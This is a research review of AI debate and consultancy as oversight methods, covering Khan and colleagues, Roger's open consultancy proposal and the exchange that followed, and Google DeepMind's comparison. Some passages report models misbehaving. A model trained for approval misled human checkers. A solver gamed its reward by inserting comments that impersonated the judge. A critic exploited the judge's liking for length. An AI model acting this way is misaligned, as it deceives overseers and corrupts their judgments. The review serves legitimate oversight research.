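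The fixed-accuracy assumption can fail badly, as GPT-4's figures show. Its h was lower than its d, so the formula predicts that judges would do worse as GPT-4 became more accurate, with their accuracy falling to about 75% if GPT-4 were right 90% of the time. But judges who knew it was right that often could score 90% by always agreeing with it.

Accuracy in debate would not stay at 84% either. If the experts usually knew the correct answer and the judge could see which answer they preferred, the judge would start the debate with the same advantage. Michael later used this point to defend the 50/50 rule in a comment on *Open consultancy*, a proposal to let consultants choose their own answers. A fair test would therefore have to change the starting odds for both protocols and rerun the sessions.

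## Debate between language models: one experiment, several possible gains

When GPT-4 argued in the New York University study, debate had no advantage over consultancy. In February 2024, three months later, Khan and colleagues reported a large advantage, using a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and a method for selecting its most persuasive arguments. When GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, it scored 28 points higher with debate than without help, 22 points higher than with consultancy, and 17 points lower than when it could read the story. Human judges also scored 28 points higher with debate than without help, but only 10 points higher than with consultancy.

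### How the experiment worked

As in the New York study, judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story from the QuALITY dataset, without seeing the story. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of the dataset's untimed readers had answered correctly but fewer than half of its timed readers had.

A debate lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, which capped both kinds of transcript at 900 words. The researchers added this word limit partway through their trials with human judges, to check whether debate was winning only because its transcripts were longer. Debate still beat consultancy after the change.

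The researchers told judges to trust only quotations that software had matched to the story. Model judges ignored this instruction and trusted invented quotations as readily as real ones until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

To make the experts persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge could not see the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade the judge, and the highest-scoring version went into the transcript. Nothing in this process rewarded accuracy. Because the same model selected and judged the arguments, the chosen ones were those this particular judge was likely to find persuasive.

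For model judges, the researchers ran every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with the wrong one.

The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how often the recruits agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, and the model judge's main scores come from the same 47 questions.

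### The gains

The lower half of the table is calculated from the upper half, with debate's exact score of 75.6% for the model judge.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the source | 92.5% | 89% (earlier study) |
| *Debate's gain over the unassisted judge* | +28 | +28 |
| *Debate's gain over consultancy* | +22 | +10 |
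| *Debate's gain over the judge with the source* | −17 | −1 |
| *Share of the gap that debate recovered* | 62% | 97% |
| *Share of the gap that consultancy recovered* | 13% | 62% |

In their abstract, Khan and colleagues compare debate's accuracy of 76% for the model judge and 88% for human judges with unassisted scores of 48% and 60%, a gain of 28 points in each case. This shows that judges learned something from the experts, which is easy to achieve when the judges can't see the story, but it doesn't show that a second expert was needed. Human judges gained 18 of the 28 points from a single consultant who was lying half the time, and debate added the other 10. The model judge gained only 6 points from the consultant, and debate added 22. A reader who sees only the abstract would think debate had done the same thing for both kinds of judge.

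The consultancy scores appear in the introduction, and in an appendix the researchers name consultancy as the baseline to use when the source is hidden. But a gain over consultancy can also mislead. Debate's gain was twice as large for the model judge as for people because the model did so badly with a lone consultant. People were more accurate than the model with both protocols, by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy.

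The model judge and the experts were both GPT-4-Turbo, so the 92.5% the judge scored with access to the story is roughly what an expert would have scored by answering the question directly. Deferring to an honest expert would therefore have beaten debate with the model judge by 17 points and debate with human judges by about 4. But the experiment is about experts whose honesty can't be assumed, and deferring to them offers no protection if they are dishonest.

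### How firm the floor and ceiling are

The shares of the gap are less certain for the human judges than for the model. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had access to the stories, so they took the 89% ceiling from the creators of QuALITY, whose readers chose among four options on a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher, because they kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. If the ceiling were 100%, debate's share would fall from 97% to 70% and consultancy's from 62% to 45%.

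The floor, which is the unassisted human score, has a similar problem. It comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, and some sets of questions may have been easier to guess than others. Debate's accuracy with human judges ranged from 86% to 92% across experiments, though the researchers were also changing prompts and models.

The model judge's scores all come from the same questions, but there are only 47 of them. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so consultancy's 6-point gain over no help could easily be noise. Debate's lead is more secure, because the researchers repeated the model comparison on 400 questions and debate was again significantly better than both consultancy and no help. In that larger test, debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

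### Better consultants, lower baseline

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were by changing the model, the number of versions of each argument it could choose from, and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. As the experts became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy and rose in debate, which widened the gap between the protocols.

The fall follows from how consultancy is scored. With h and d again as the judge's accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants, the judge accepts a correct consultant's answer with probability h and a wrong one's with probability 1 − d. So

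consultant's win rate = (h + 1 − d)/2

consultancy accuracy = (h + d)/2 = ½ + h − win rate

If honest consultants already convince the judge nearly every time, h has little room to rise, and every extra point of win rate costs about a point of accuracy. Suppose h is 95% and better arguments push d down from 45% to 25%. The consultant's win rate climbs from 75% to 85%, and accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

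The researchers found that the selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so accuracy fell. It would have risen if honest consultants had gained more. They suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left dishonest consultants more room to improve.

Some of that improvement may have come from models making fewer blunders. Models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to, which revealed the right answer to the judge. After one minor edit to the consultant's prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of all questions. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts to raise the experts' win rates, and they warn other researchers against tuning for judge accuracy, which can favor prompts that make experts concede. Selecting the most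 persuasive of 16 arguments should also filter out concessions, so part of the baseline's decline may have come from consultants conceding less often.

In debate, the optimisation helped the honest side more. The researchers ran a tournament in which 20 debaters each argued both sides of every question and received chess-style ratings. Debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When two copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was stronger. Having an opponent apparently changes which side benefits from better arguments, at least when both sides can quote from the story.

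A small replication gives some idea of the scores without optimisation. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the researchers' code with GPT-4-Turbo on 40 questions, using the first argument the model wrote. The judge was right 97.5% of the time with honest consultants and 32.5% with dishonest ones, an average of 65%, compared with 54% in the original experiment. This fits the reported decline, although the samples are too small to prove it. Debate scored 82.5%, compared with 76% in the original, so this comparison shows no sign that optimisation helped debate, but the standard error of the replication's debate score is about 6 points.

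Fleming reports the consultancy average as 57.5%, but the counts in the same table (39 and 13 correct answers out of 40 each) give 65%. This error in the baseline inflates debate's gain over consultancy from 17.5 points to 25.

How much the decline matters depends on whether real training would have the same effect. Khan argued in an online comment that best-of-N sampling is a good approximation of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. If so, a lone adviser trained to win approval could become harder to catch when it is wrong, and the falling baseline points to a risk in ordinary oversight. The fall in accuracy still depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the invented example, d fell by 20 points, which lowers accuracy by 10 points when half the consultants are dishonest. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same fall in d would lower it by 2 points.

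### Rounds, votes and quotations

The number of rounds was one of several seemingly minor choices that also changed the gap between debate and consultancy. When the researchers allowed up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge improved in consultancy but not in debate, and weaker judges became less accurate in debate after the second round. They think repeated questioning made the judge less likely to go along with the consultant. Their main comparison stopped at three rounds, so longer sessions, like the open-ended ones in the New York study, would probably have shown a smaller gain from debate.

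Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the model judge raised its accuracy by 4 points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. If most of a judge's individual verdicts on a question are wrong, voting makes a wrong final answer more likely. Using a more capable judge also raised accuracy much more in debate than in consultancy, where it hardly changed. Debate's gain over consultancy thus grew with the quality of the judge as well as the skill of the experts.

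Khan and colleagues tried sessions in which experts could only argue, sessions in which they could only quote, and sessions in which they could do both. The judge did worst with arguments alone, because dishonest experts could lie more easily. In both debate and consultancy, it did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Full debate would therefore have shown a loss against a baseline in which the judge reads only the two sides' quotations. The researchers kept the arguments because they make transcripts easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models.

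Parrish and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when quotations helped human readers and written arguments added nothing. Those readers could look up each quotation in the story, but GPT-4-Turbo could not. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the chance to explain seems to have helped the dishonest side more, although one might expect explanations to be more useful to a judge that never sees the context.

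### Human judges, with and without questions

The researchers tested two versions of each protocol with human judges, who read a finished transcript in the static version and could comment or ask questions between rounds in the interactive one. Static consultancy transcripts also contained questions, but GPT-4-Turbo had asked them.

Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). The interactive result is close to the p = 0.04 that Michael and colleagues reported for human debaters, in sessions where judges could also ask questions. The 953 judgments are weaker evidence than the same number on separate questions would be, because 21 people answered the same 47 questions.

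Debate accuracy was identical in the two versions, and each judge did about as many static sessions as interactive ones. The larger p-value for interactive sessions therefore suggests that consultancy did somewhat better when people could ask their own questions. The evidence is weak, because the researchers found no significant difference between the versions. If the effect is real, static consultancy is the easier baseline to beat, because the judge has to rely on another model's questions.

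Even when judges could ask questions, they often failed to get the evidence they needed from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong judgment. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to extract key evidence, compared with 52% in the New York study. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. More skilled honest debaters could fix many of those errors, and the researchers conclude that the limit on accuracy was the debaters' skill.

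A further test with weaker experts supports that conclusion. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were the debaters, human judges were noticeably less accurate. These models were also less persuasive as consultants, and judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was honest.

### Tasks without a hidden text

Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and they report the results in an appendix. GPT-4 argued both sides of questions from ten standard test sets and also served as the judge. Debate did worse than GPT-4 alone on nine of the ten. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

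These tests used a strict baseline, the best score on each set from four ways of prompting a single model: asking it directly, showing it five solved examples, having it reason step by step, or having it plan before answering. Taking the best of four scores gives the baseline a small advantage from luck, but the standard is fair because anyone deciding whether to use debate could also choose the best prompt.

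With GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging, accuracy on datasets such as MMLU was no higher than when Claude 2 answered directly. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from the debates. They thought the test should be repeated with the next generation of models, and Kenton and colleagues studied the question later that year on a wider range of tasks.

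Khan and colleagues' other explanations concern the questions. GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of them correctly on each of the original sets, so debate had less room to improve accuracy, and reading a transcript could lead the judge to abandon a right answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a convincing case. Debaters also found it hard to argue for wrong answers in subjects such as mathematics, and often gave up. Questions about a long story avoid most of these difficulties, because the story nearly always contains a line that appears to support the wrong answer, and a judge who can't read the story has to depend on the debaters.

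## Should the consultant choose its own answer? An exchange between researchers

About a month after Khan and colleagues reported their results, Fabien Roger argued that researchers were comparing debate with too weak an alternative. In *Open consultancy*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 12 March 2024, he proposed training a consultant to pick whichever answer it can defend most convincingly, and said that anyone working on debate should check that it beats this simpler method. Julian Michael and Akbir Khan, whose studies had established assigned consultancy as the baseline, both replied. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for finding out how debate works. The exchange did not settle whether a lone consultant trained his way would tell the truth, because that depends on experiments that had not been run.

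### Roger's procedure

A judge who is trusted but not an expert answers a two-option question with advice from an expert that may be scheming, that is, working against the judge while appearing to help. In both forms of consultancy, the expert is trained using the judge's reactions.

| Step | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a side | A random draw decides | The expert decides |
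| Arguing | The expert justifies that side | The expert justifies that side |
| Reward in training | The judge's estimate of how likely that side is to be correct | The same |
| Answering a new question | A random draw picks a side, the expert argues for it, and the judge's verdict is the answer | The expert picks a side, and that choice is the answer |

In open consultancy, the judge influences new answers only through the consultant's training. The score is how often the trained consultant picks the correct answer, which amounts to deferring to a model that has learned to convince the judge. Most experiments on open consultancy measure something else. Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison and the experiments by Elasky and colleagues both score the judge's verdict, and neither used consultants trained to be convincing.

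Roger points out that his procedure is very close to ordinary training on human ratings. Michael and colleagues had meant assigned consultancy to represent the worst case of that same training. Roger's procedure still differs from ordinary training in some ways, because raters also reward qualities other than persuasiveness, and the model that scores the outputs may already have learned many of the correct answers.

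The judge must ignore that the consultant chose its side. A judge who noticed that the consultant was usually right might start approving everything, and the consultant would then earn full reward whatever it wrote. If the judge also needs training, *Open consultancy* recommends using similar questions with known answers and a consultant whose sides are drawn at random, so Roger's method still uses assigned consultancy in that case.

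### When the truth is the better choice

A scheming expert has a reason to argue for the truth if the truth is easier to argue for. Let T be the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing the expert's best argument for it, and F the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the expert's best argument for the wrong answer. An expert that knows both numbers and has learned to maximise its reward argues for the correct answer exactly when T > F.

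The table applies this to four invented questions, with a judge who accepts any claim rated above 0.5.

| T | F | Assigned consultancy is right | Open consultancy is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

On the second question, the judge believes whatever the consultant argues, so assigned consultancy is no better than a coin toss. Open consultancy still gets the right answer because the expert responds to the small difference between 0.9 and 0.8. A judge who accepted only claims rated above 0.85 would do as well in assigned consultancy as in open consultancy, but would have to know how convincing a correct answer should be.

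Assigned consultancy does better only on the third question, where its verdict is again a coin toss. Roger replies that if you knew the judge couldn't tell true arguments from false ones on a question, you should have tossed a coin yourself instead of consulting an AI. That is true if you know which questions those are, but an overseer who doesn't know will accept a wrong answer every time on a question like the third if the consultant chooses its own answer.

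The averages from the earlier experiments support Roger's position. Judges in the New York University study accepted 88% of the correct answers that human consultants defended and 40% of the wrong ones. Roger cites a similar difference in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, which persisted when they selected the most persuasive arguments. Selection narrowed the difference in win rates, but he expects the difference to widen if measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which he considers the natural scale for rewarding persuasion. In an invented example, selection raises the win rate of honest consultants from 90% to 99% and that of dishonest ones from 50% to 70%. The difference falls from 40 percentage points to 29, but in log odds it grows from 2.2 to 3.7.

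Averages can't show how many questions have a falsehood that is easier to defend than the truth. But a model can exploit such questions only if it recognises them in advance. Roger expected models of that time to be fairly bad at this, which would make honesty their best strategy on most questions.

### The toy models

Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate, and gave three simplified cases. In the first, the truth has a slight advantage, but an argument's convincingness is mostly luck. The correct answer's convincingness is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and the wrong answer's from one with mean −ε and the same standard deviation, where ε is much smaller than σ. The draws are independent, the expert can't predict them, and hearing the two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is.

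Debate gets the right answer when the correct side has the higher draw. The difference between the draws has mean 2ε and standard deviation √2σ, so

probability that debate is right = Φ(√2 ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Taking ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, debate is right about 56% of the time. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any argument with a draw above zero is right with probability Φ(0.1), or about 54%. The open consultant has to choose before it knows how its argument will turn out. It expects 0.1 from the truth and −0.1 from the falsehood, so it always argues for the truth and scores 100%. Debate is 2 points better than assigned consultancy and 44 points worse than open consultancy.

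Open consultancy does so well in this toy model because training averages over many noisy judgments. After 800 judgments of true arguments and 800 of false ones, the expected difference of 0.2 in average reward has a standard error of only 0.05, so training can detect an advantage that barely affects any single verdict. Debate could use the same averaging. Roger describes "distilled debate", in which a model predicts who would win a debate and the prediction becomes the answer. It would also be right every time in this model. The 44-point gap therefore comes from replacing a single verdict with a trained prediction, not from removing the opponent.

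Open consultancy's 100% also depends on whether the expert knows which questions favour the falsehood. Suppose the falsehood has the advantage on a fifth of the questions. If the expert can recognise those questions, open consultancy falls to 80% and debate to 53%. If it can't, it does best by telling the truth on every question, and open consultancy stays at 100%.

In the second toy model, the expert must support its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, but the judge reads only Spanish and the expert doesn't know this. A Spanish quotation for the correct side makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge 50% confident in each answer. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate gives the correct answer 51% of the time. An open consultant gets a slightly higher average reward by always telling the truth, because the judge might be able to read the quotation,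 so its answers are always correct.

The third concerns mathematical statements that can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to guess. A debater with an assigned side takes a risk by doing the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time it will support the other side. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose its answer, and the judge may see this as a sign of good faith. Roger calls open consultancy "CoT-before" (CoT is short for chain of thought) when the model reasons before committing to an answer.

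### Michael's reply

Michael agreed that baselines for debate needed more thought, but said that nothing in the proposal was specific to consultancy. In proper debate training, he said, the reward for winning would also train the part of the system that chooses the answer. The model would learn to pick the answer most likely to convince the judge, then defend it against the next most likely one. It could also reason before choosing. He thought open consultancy should be compared with this open form of debate.

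Like his group's study, he defended the 50/50 rule as a way to keep the protocols' scores comparable. A judge who always agrees with a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without supervising it at all. That strategy isn't available in a debate that gives the judge no indication of which answer the model prefers. Researchers could try to correct for the different starting odds, but the results would be harder to interpret, and human judges might find it harder to give well-calibrated probabilities.

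Michael's other reason was that differences between protocols are easier to detect when judges start from 50% accuracy. Suppose one protocol corrects 60% of the errors a judge would otherwise make, another corrects 40%, and neither introduces new ones. Judges who start at 50% would score 80% with the first protocol and 70% with the second, while judges who start at 90% would score 96% and 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need roughly 300 questions per protocol if judges start at 50% and 1,900 if they start at 90%.

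There was also a practical reason to start with even odds, which were the obvious choice. Nobody had yet got debate training to work, so there was no debate-trained model to supply probabilities for the answers. Michael said that he, at least, had never meant assigned consultancy as a way of answering questions in practice.

He also conceded that experiments with fixed pairs of answers could miss important effects. Consultancy might catch up with debate during training, or the two methods might produce different kinds of errors. Judges might also stop paying attention once a model became fairly reliable. One remedy would be to focus supervision on the cases where the model tends to be wrong, which would bring the starting odds back towards 50/50.

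Roger accepted that debate used as a training reward would share the benefits of open consultancy. He was less sure that it would share the benefit of reasoning before answering. A model can search for reasoning that supports the correct answer, but the same search may work badly for the wrong one, so a debate would have to combine the open consultant's reasoning with arguments written afterwards for each side. He agreed that this would capture most of the benefit. But on some tasks the reasoning would be much stronger evidence than the arguments, and he found it odd to call that debate.

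### Khan's objection

Khan disputed the idea that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol. The same argument may persuade a judge who hears it alone but fail once an opponent has answered it. He thought the truth might well be easier to argue for in debate, but saw no reason to assume this in consultancy, where a non-expert judge hears only one side.

His example was whether the square root of 3 is rational. He could write a plausible argument for either answer, and a judge who heard only one of them would accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose, so the judge's confidence in the two debaters must add up to 1, while T and F come from separate consultations and can both be high.

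This explains well why assigned consultancy fails, but high values of T and F don't by themselves make open consultancy fail. If the judge gives the true argument 0.90 and the false one 0.88, assigned consultancy scores 50% and a well-trained open consultant is always right. If the numbers are reversed, the open consultant is always wrong. Open consultancy is fragile in such cases because its result depends on which side has the tiny advantage. Making the judge choose between two sides in debate doesn't guarantee the right answer either, since the judge could be 70% sure of the wrong side. An opponent helps by identifying the false step in the bad proof, provided the judge can follow the point.

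Khan rejected the first toy model for a related reason. The model assumes that neither argument changes when the two are put side by side, which removes the interaction that makes debate useful. Roger had called his assumptions somewhat unrealistic. The model does show that open consultancy can win when rebuttals add nothing, but it provides little evidence about tasks where rebuttals matter.

Khan also said that when the falsehood is more convincing, assigned consultancy is certainly better than open consultancy, because a scheming consultant will take every chance to mislead. That claim is too strong, because if the judge rejects the true argument and accepts the false one, as on the fourth question in the earlier table, the judge is always wrong under both forms.

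### Understanding debate or choosing a method

In his reply to Michael, Roger distinguished two questions that a debate experiment might address. The first is how to make debate work, for which he accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline". The second is how to use experts that can't be trusted, for which he thought debate should be compared with the best alternative that is also robust to scheming.

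A baseline for understanding debate should differ from it in as few ways as possible. Assigned consultancy meets that standard fairly well, because the judge starts with the same odds in both protocols and only debate has an opponent. The ten-point advantage of human debate in the New York University study is therefore evidence about the value of that opponent. It doesn't show whether a developer should adopt debate, because the developer wouldn't otherwise make an adviser defend randomly assigned answers. For that decision, the relevant baseline is whatever the developer would otherwise use, even if its high score comes from the model's own knowledge.

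Most of Michael's defence of the 50/50 rule is about the purpose of the experiment, so no result could refute it. He is also right to call for comparing open consultancy with open debate, but this doesn't answer Roger's point about simplicity. If the two methods scored the same after training, a developer would have good reason to choose open consultancy because it needs only one expert.

Khan's objection is empirical. Researchers can measure whether the truth is easier for a lone consultant to defend, and his study and Michael's both suggest that it usually is for stories. The evidence is weaker for proofs and other technical arguments, where a judge may be unable to spot the false step. Experiments can also test whether rebuttals increase the truth's advantage and whether models can predict which falsehoods will succeed.

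In his last reply, Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate for very smart AIs, especially if they gained little from reasoning before answering, because the interaction between arguments is often important. But he still thought it was unclear when this would start to matter, and for which tasks. He said he may have overstated how far open consultancy dominates the assigned form, but maintained that an overseer should be able to identify the kinds of question on which the judge has no useful signal.

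### The predictions

Roger gave a probability of 0.7 that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if the consultant were trained with reinforcement learning. He gave a probability of 0.5 that the CoT-before version would beat both on the GPQA science questions, with a judge who was less capable or had fewer resources than the expert.

Nobody appears to have published either test. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) briefly reviews three studies of debate training, two of them on mathematics. The third, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used QuALITY and assigned the wrong answer half the time.

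The closest experiment on QuALITY, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), had no debate condition. It trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, to choose one of two answers and argue for it. The reward came from a second model that imitated human verdicts, including some that Khan and colleagues had collected. People then had three minutes to check each answer, with access to the story. Training raised their approval of the answers by 6 points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Accuracy did rise when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, so the model had room to improve. In this case at least, training for approval made the model more persuasive but did little to make it more honest. A stronger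 model that knew the right answer more often might have behaved differently.

A close approximation of the matched comparison Michael wanted now exists for mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that approved it. In the other, a copy of the model argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the copy's reward was the remaining share. The researchers scored the model's own final answers, as in Roger's procedure. In both versions, the model could reason privately before answering.

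The model trained alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems, against 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The lone model's accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising. It had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. Accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so the practical advantage of debate could be much larger than two points.

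The result supports Khan's doubts about a consultant with no opponent, though the comparison wasn't perfectly even. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning could account for some of debate's stability. The critic also needed a word limit, because in preliminary runs without one it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

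## Google DeepMind's nine-task comparison

In July 2024, four months after Roger's post, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with both forms of consultancy and with judges who answered alone. Debate beat assigned consultancy across nine tasks. It had little or no advantage over judges who answered alone when everyone saw the same material, but it usually beat them when the experts had a text that the judge couldn't read. On these tasks, consultancy scored higher than debate when the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway, even though judges caught far more of the expert's mistakes in debate.

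### Nine tasks and four judges

Most earlier experiments on debate between language models had used QuALITY, where the judge's only disadvantage is that it cannot read the text. Kenton and colleagues also wanted to include gaps in knowledge and reasoning. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave every question two possible answers.

| Kind of task | Task | What the questions ask |
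|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | QuALITY | Questions about long stories |
| Hidden source | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden source | GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science questions; the experts also see a specialist's explanation of the answer |
| Visible | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, with no explanation for anyone |
| Visible | MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects |
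| Visible | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions |
| Visible | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles; the wrong answer is a chain of reasoning with its statements negated |
| Visible | GSM8KQA | Which of two short programs solves a school mathematics problem |
| Visible, with images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures and diagrams |

When a dataset offered more than two options, the researchers usually kept the correct answer and a random wrong one. This probably helped the unassisted judge, because a random wrong answer is often easier to reject than the tempting ones Michael and colleagues had selected. On BoolQ, the judge may also know the facts without reading the article.

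Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the experts in the main comparison. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Pro 1.5 could process images, so it was the only judge on MMMU.

Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers ran every assigned consultancy once for each answer. The judge could question the consultant between rounds, but not the debaters.

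The comparison favoured debate in two ways. Every expert had a limit of 150 words per turn, so a debate could contain twice as much argument as a consultancy, whereas Khan and colleagues had given consultants twice the allowance. Debaters also wrote four versions of each turn, and Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. Neither difference seems to have mattered much. Accuracy didn't change significantly when the researchers cut both protocols to one round, and it didn't fall substantially when debaters used their first version.

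### Results against the assigned baselines

Kenton and colleagues report accuracies mainly in charts, with significance tests. Each test compares two protocols on the same questions by randomly swapping their results 10,000 times and counting how often the swapped results differ by as much as the real ones. The table compares debate with the unassisted judge.

| Judge | Hidden-source tasks | Visible text tasks |
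|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, debate did not differ significantly from Pro 1.5 answering alone (p = 0.11).

Taken alone, the comparison with assigned consultancy suggests that debate helps with every kind of task. The evidence is slightly weaker on the image task, where the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix reports that the difference between consultancy and debate did not have a low p-value.

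Debate looks much less effective on the visible tasks when the baseline is the unassisted judge. It clearly helped only GPT-3.5 there, and even that result is fragile because a common correction for testing four judges would require a p-value below 0.0125.

On the hidden-source tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article itself, including Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debate. Much of what the other judges gained from debate may therefore have been information that a judge with access to the article would not have needed from an expert.

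The researchers wrote that "it's likely that consultancy is a weak baseline to beat". In their view, strong evidence for debate would be a significant improvement over the unassisted judge, and ideally a score as high as that of the judge with the article. They say they found neither. That slightly understates their hidden-source results, where debate beat three of the four unassisted judges, but it is fair for the visible tasks.

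They think GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges. On visible tasks, a Pro 1.5 judge is as capable as the debaters, so there is no capability gap for debate to make up for. They also think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. This interpretation excludes the two judges for which debate did worst. The reason for excluding Pro 1.5 follows from the experiment's design, but the case against Gemma rests mostly on the results. Later work makes it more plausible that judges need a minimum ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improved over their baselines on code and logic tasks when the judge was above a capability threshold.

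### Why debate rarely beat a direct answer

To find out what went wrong on the visible tasks, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had judged incorrectly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge failed to use the point. On QuALITY, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that most failed debates with human judges involved an honest debater who chose poor quotations. Better debaters could fix that problem, but they would help less when the judge hears the right objection and doesn't act on it.

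The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six of the twelve came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its own favour, so they reflect problems with the questions more than with debate. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, the question could not be settled without outside information.

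The researchers also suspect that the models' training favours the direct-answer baselines. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions, since people tend to use them that way, and choose between training methods partly by scores on question-answering tests. Models are trained less on weighing two opposing arguments. If this is right, results from off-the-shelf models understate how useful debate could be, and the gap should shrink once developers train models to judge debates. The researchers propose such training, and running the comparison with human judges.

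The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The logic debates fit it, because the judge ignored a good rebuttal. But showing judges six worked examples did not significantly improve their accuracy, as it might have if the format was the main obstacle. Letting judges reason in writing before their verdict made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning over the experts' better reasoning. None of these tests is a substitute for training a judge, so the explanation remains possible but unproven.

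The judge may also have seen some of the test questions during its original training, since the datasets are public. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of the study, one of the researchers doubted that the team had checked in any depth, but expected any leakage to affect the compared methods similarly. Even if it did affect them similarly, debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy on questions whose answers it has memorized.

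### Open consultancy and open debate from the same transcripts

Kenton and colleagues were the first to measure open debate, which they compared with open consultancy. They reused existing conversations for both. For open consultancy, they had a consultancy for each answer to every question, so they asked the expert model to answer each question directly and kept only the consultancy in which it had defended that answer. On hidden-source tasks, the model read the article before answering.

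For open debate, the researchers kept all the existing debates and labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's direct answer as the protagonist. The judge was not told which debater this was.

Open debate and ordinary debate have almost exactly the same accuracy, because relabelling a debate doesn't change the judge's verdict. The small difference comes only from how the researchers handled rare invalid answers. Consultancy scores do change, because the filter removes most of the sessions in which the consultant defended a wrong answer. Any change in debate's gain between the assigned and open comparisons therefore comes almost entirely from the consultancy baseline.

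On the hidden-source tasks, debate beat assigned consultancy but lost to open consultancy, although the second comparison used the same debates and a selection of the same consultancies. On the visible tasks, open debate and open consultancy were about equally accurate with Pro 1.5 as the judge, but the weaker judges did worse in debate. On the image task, the two were about equally accurate.

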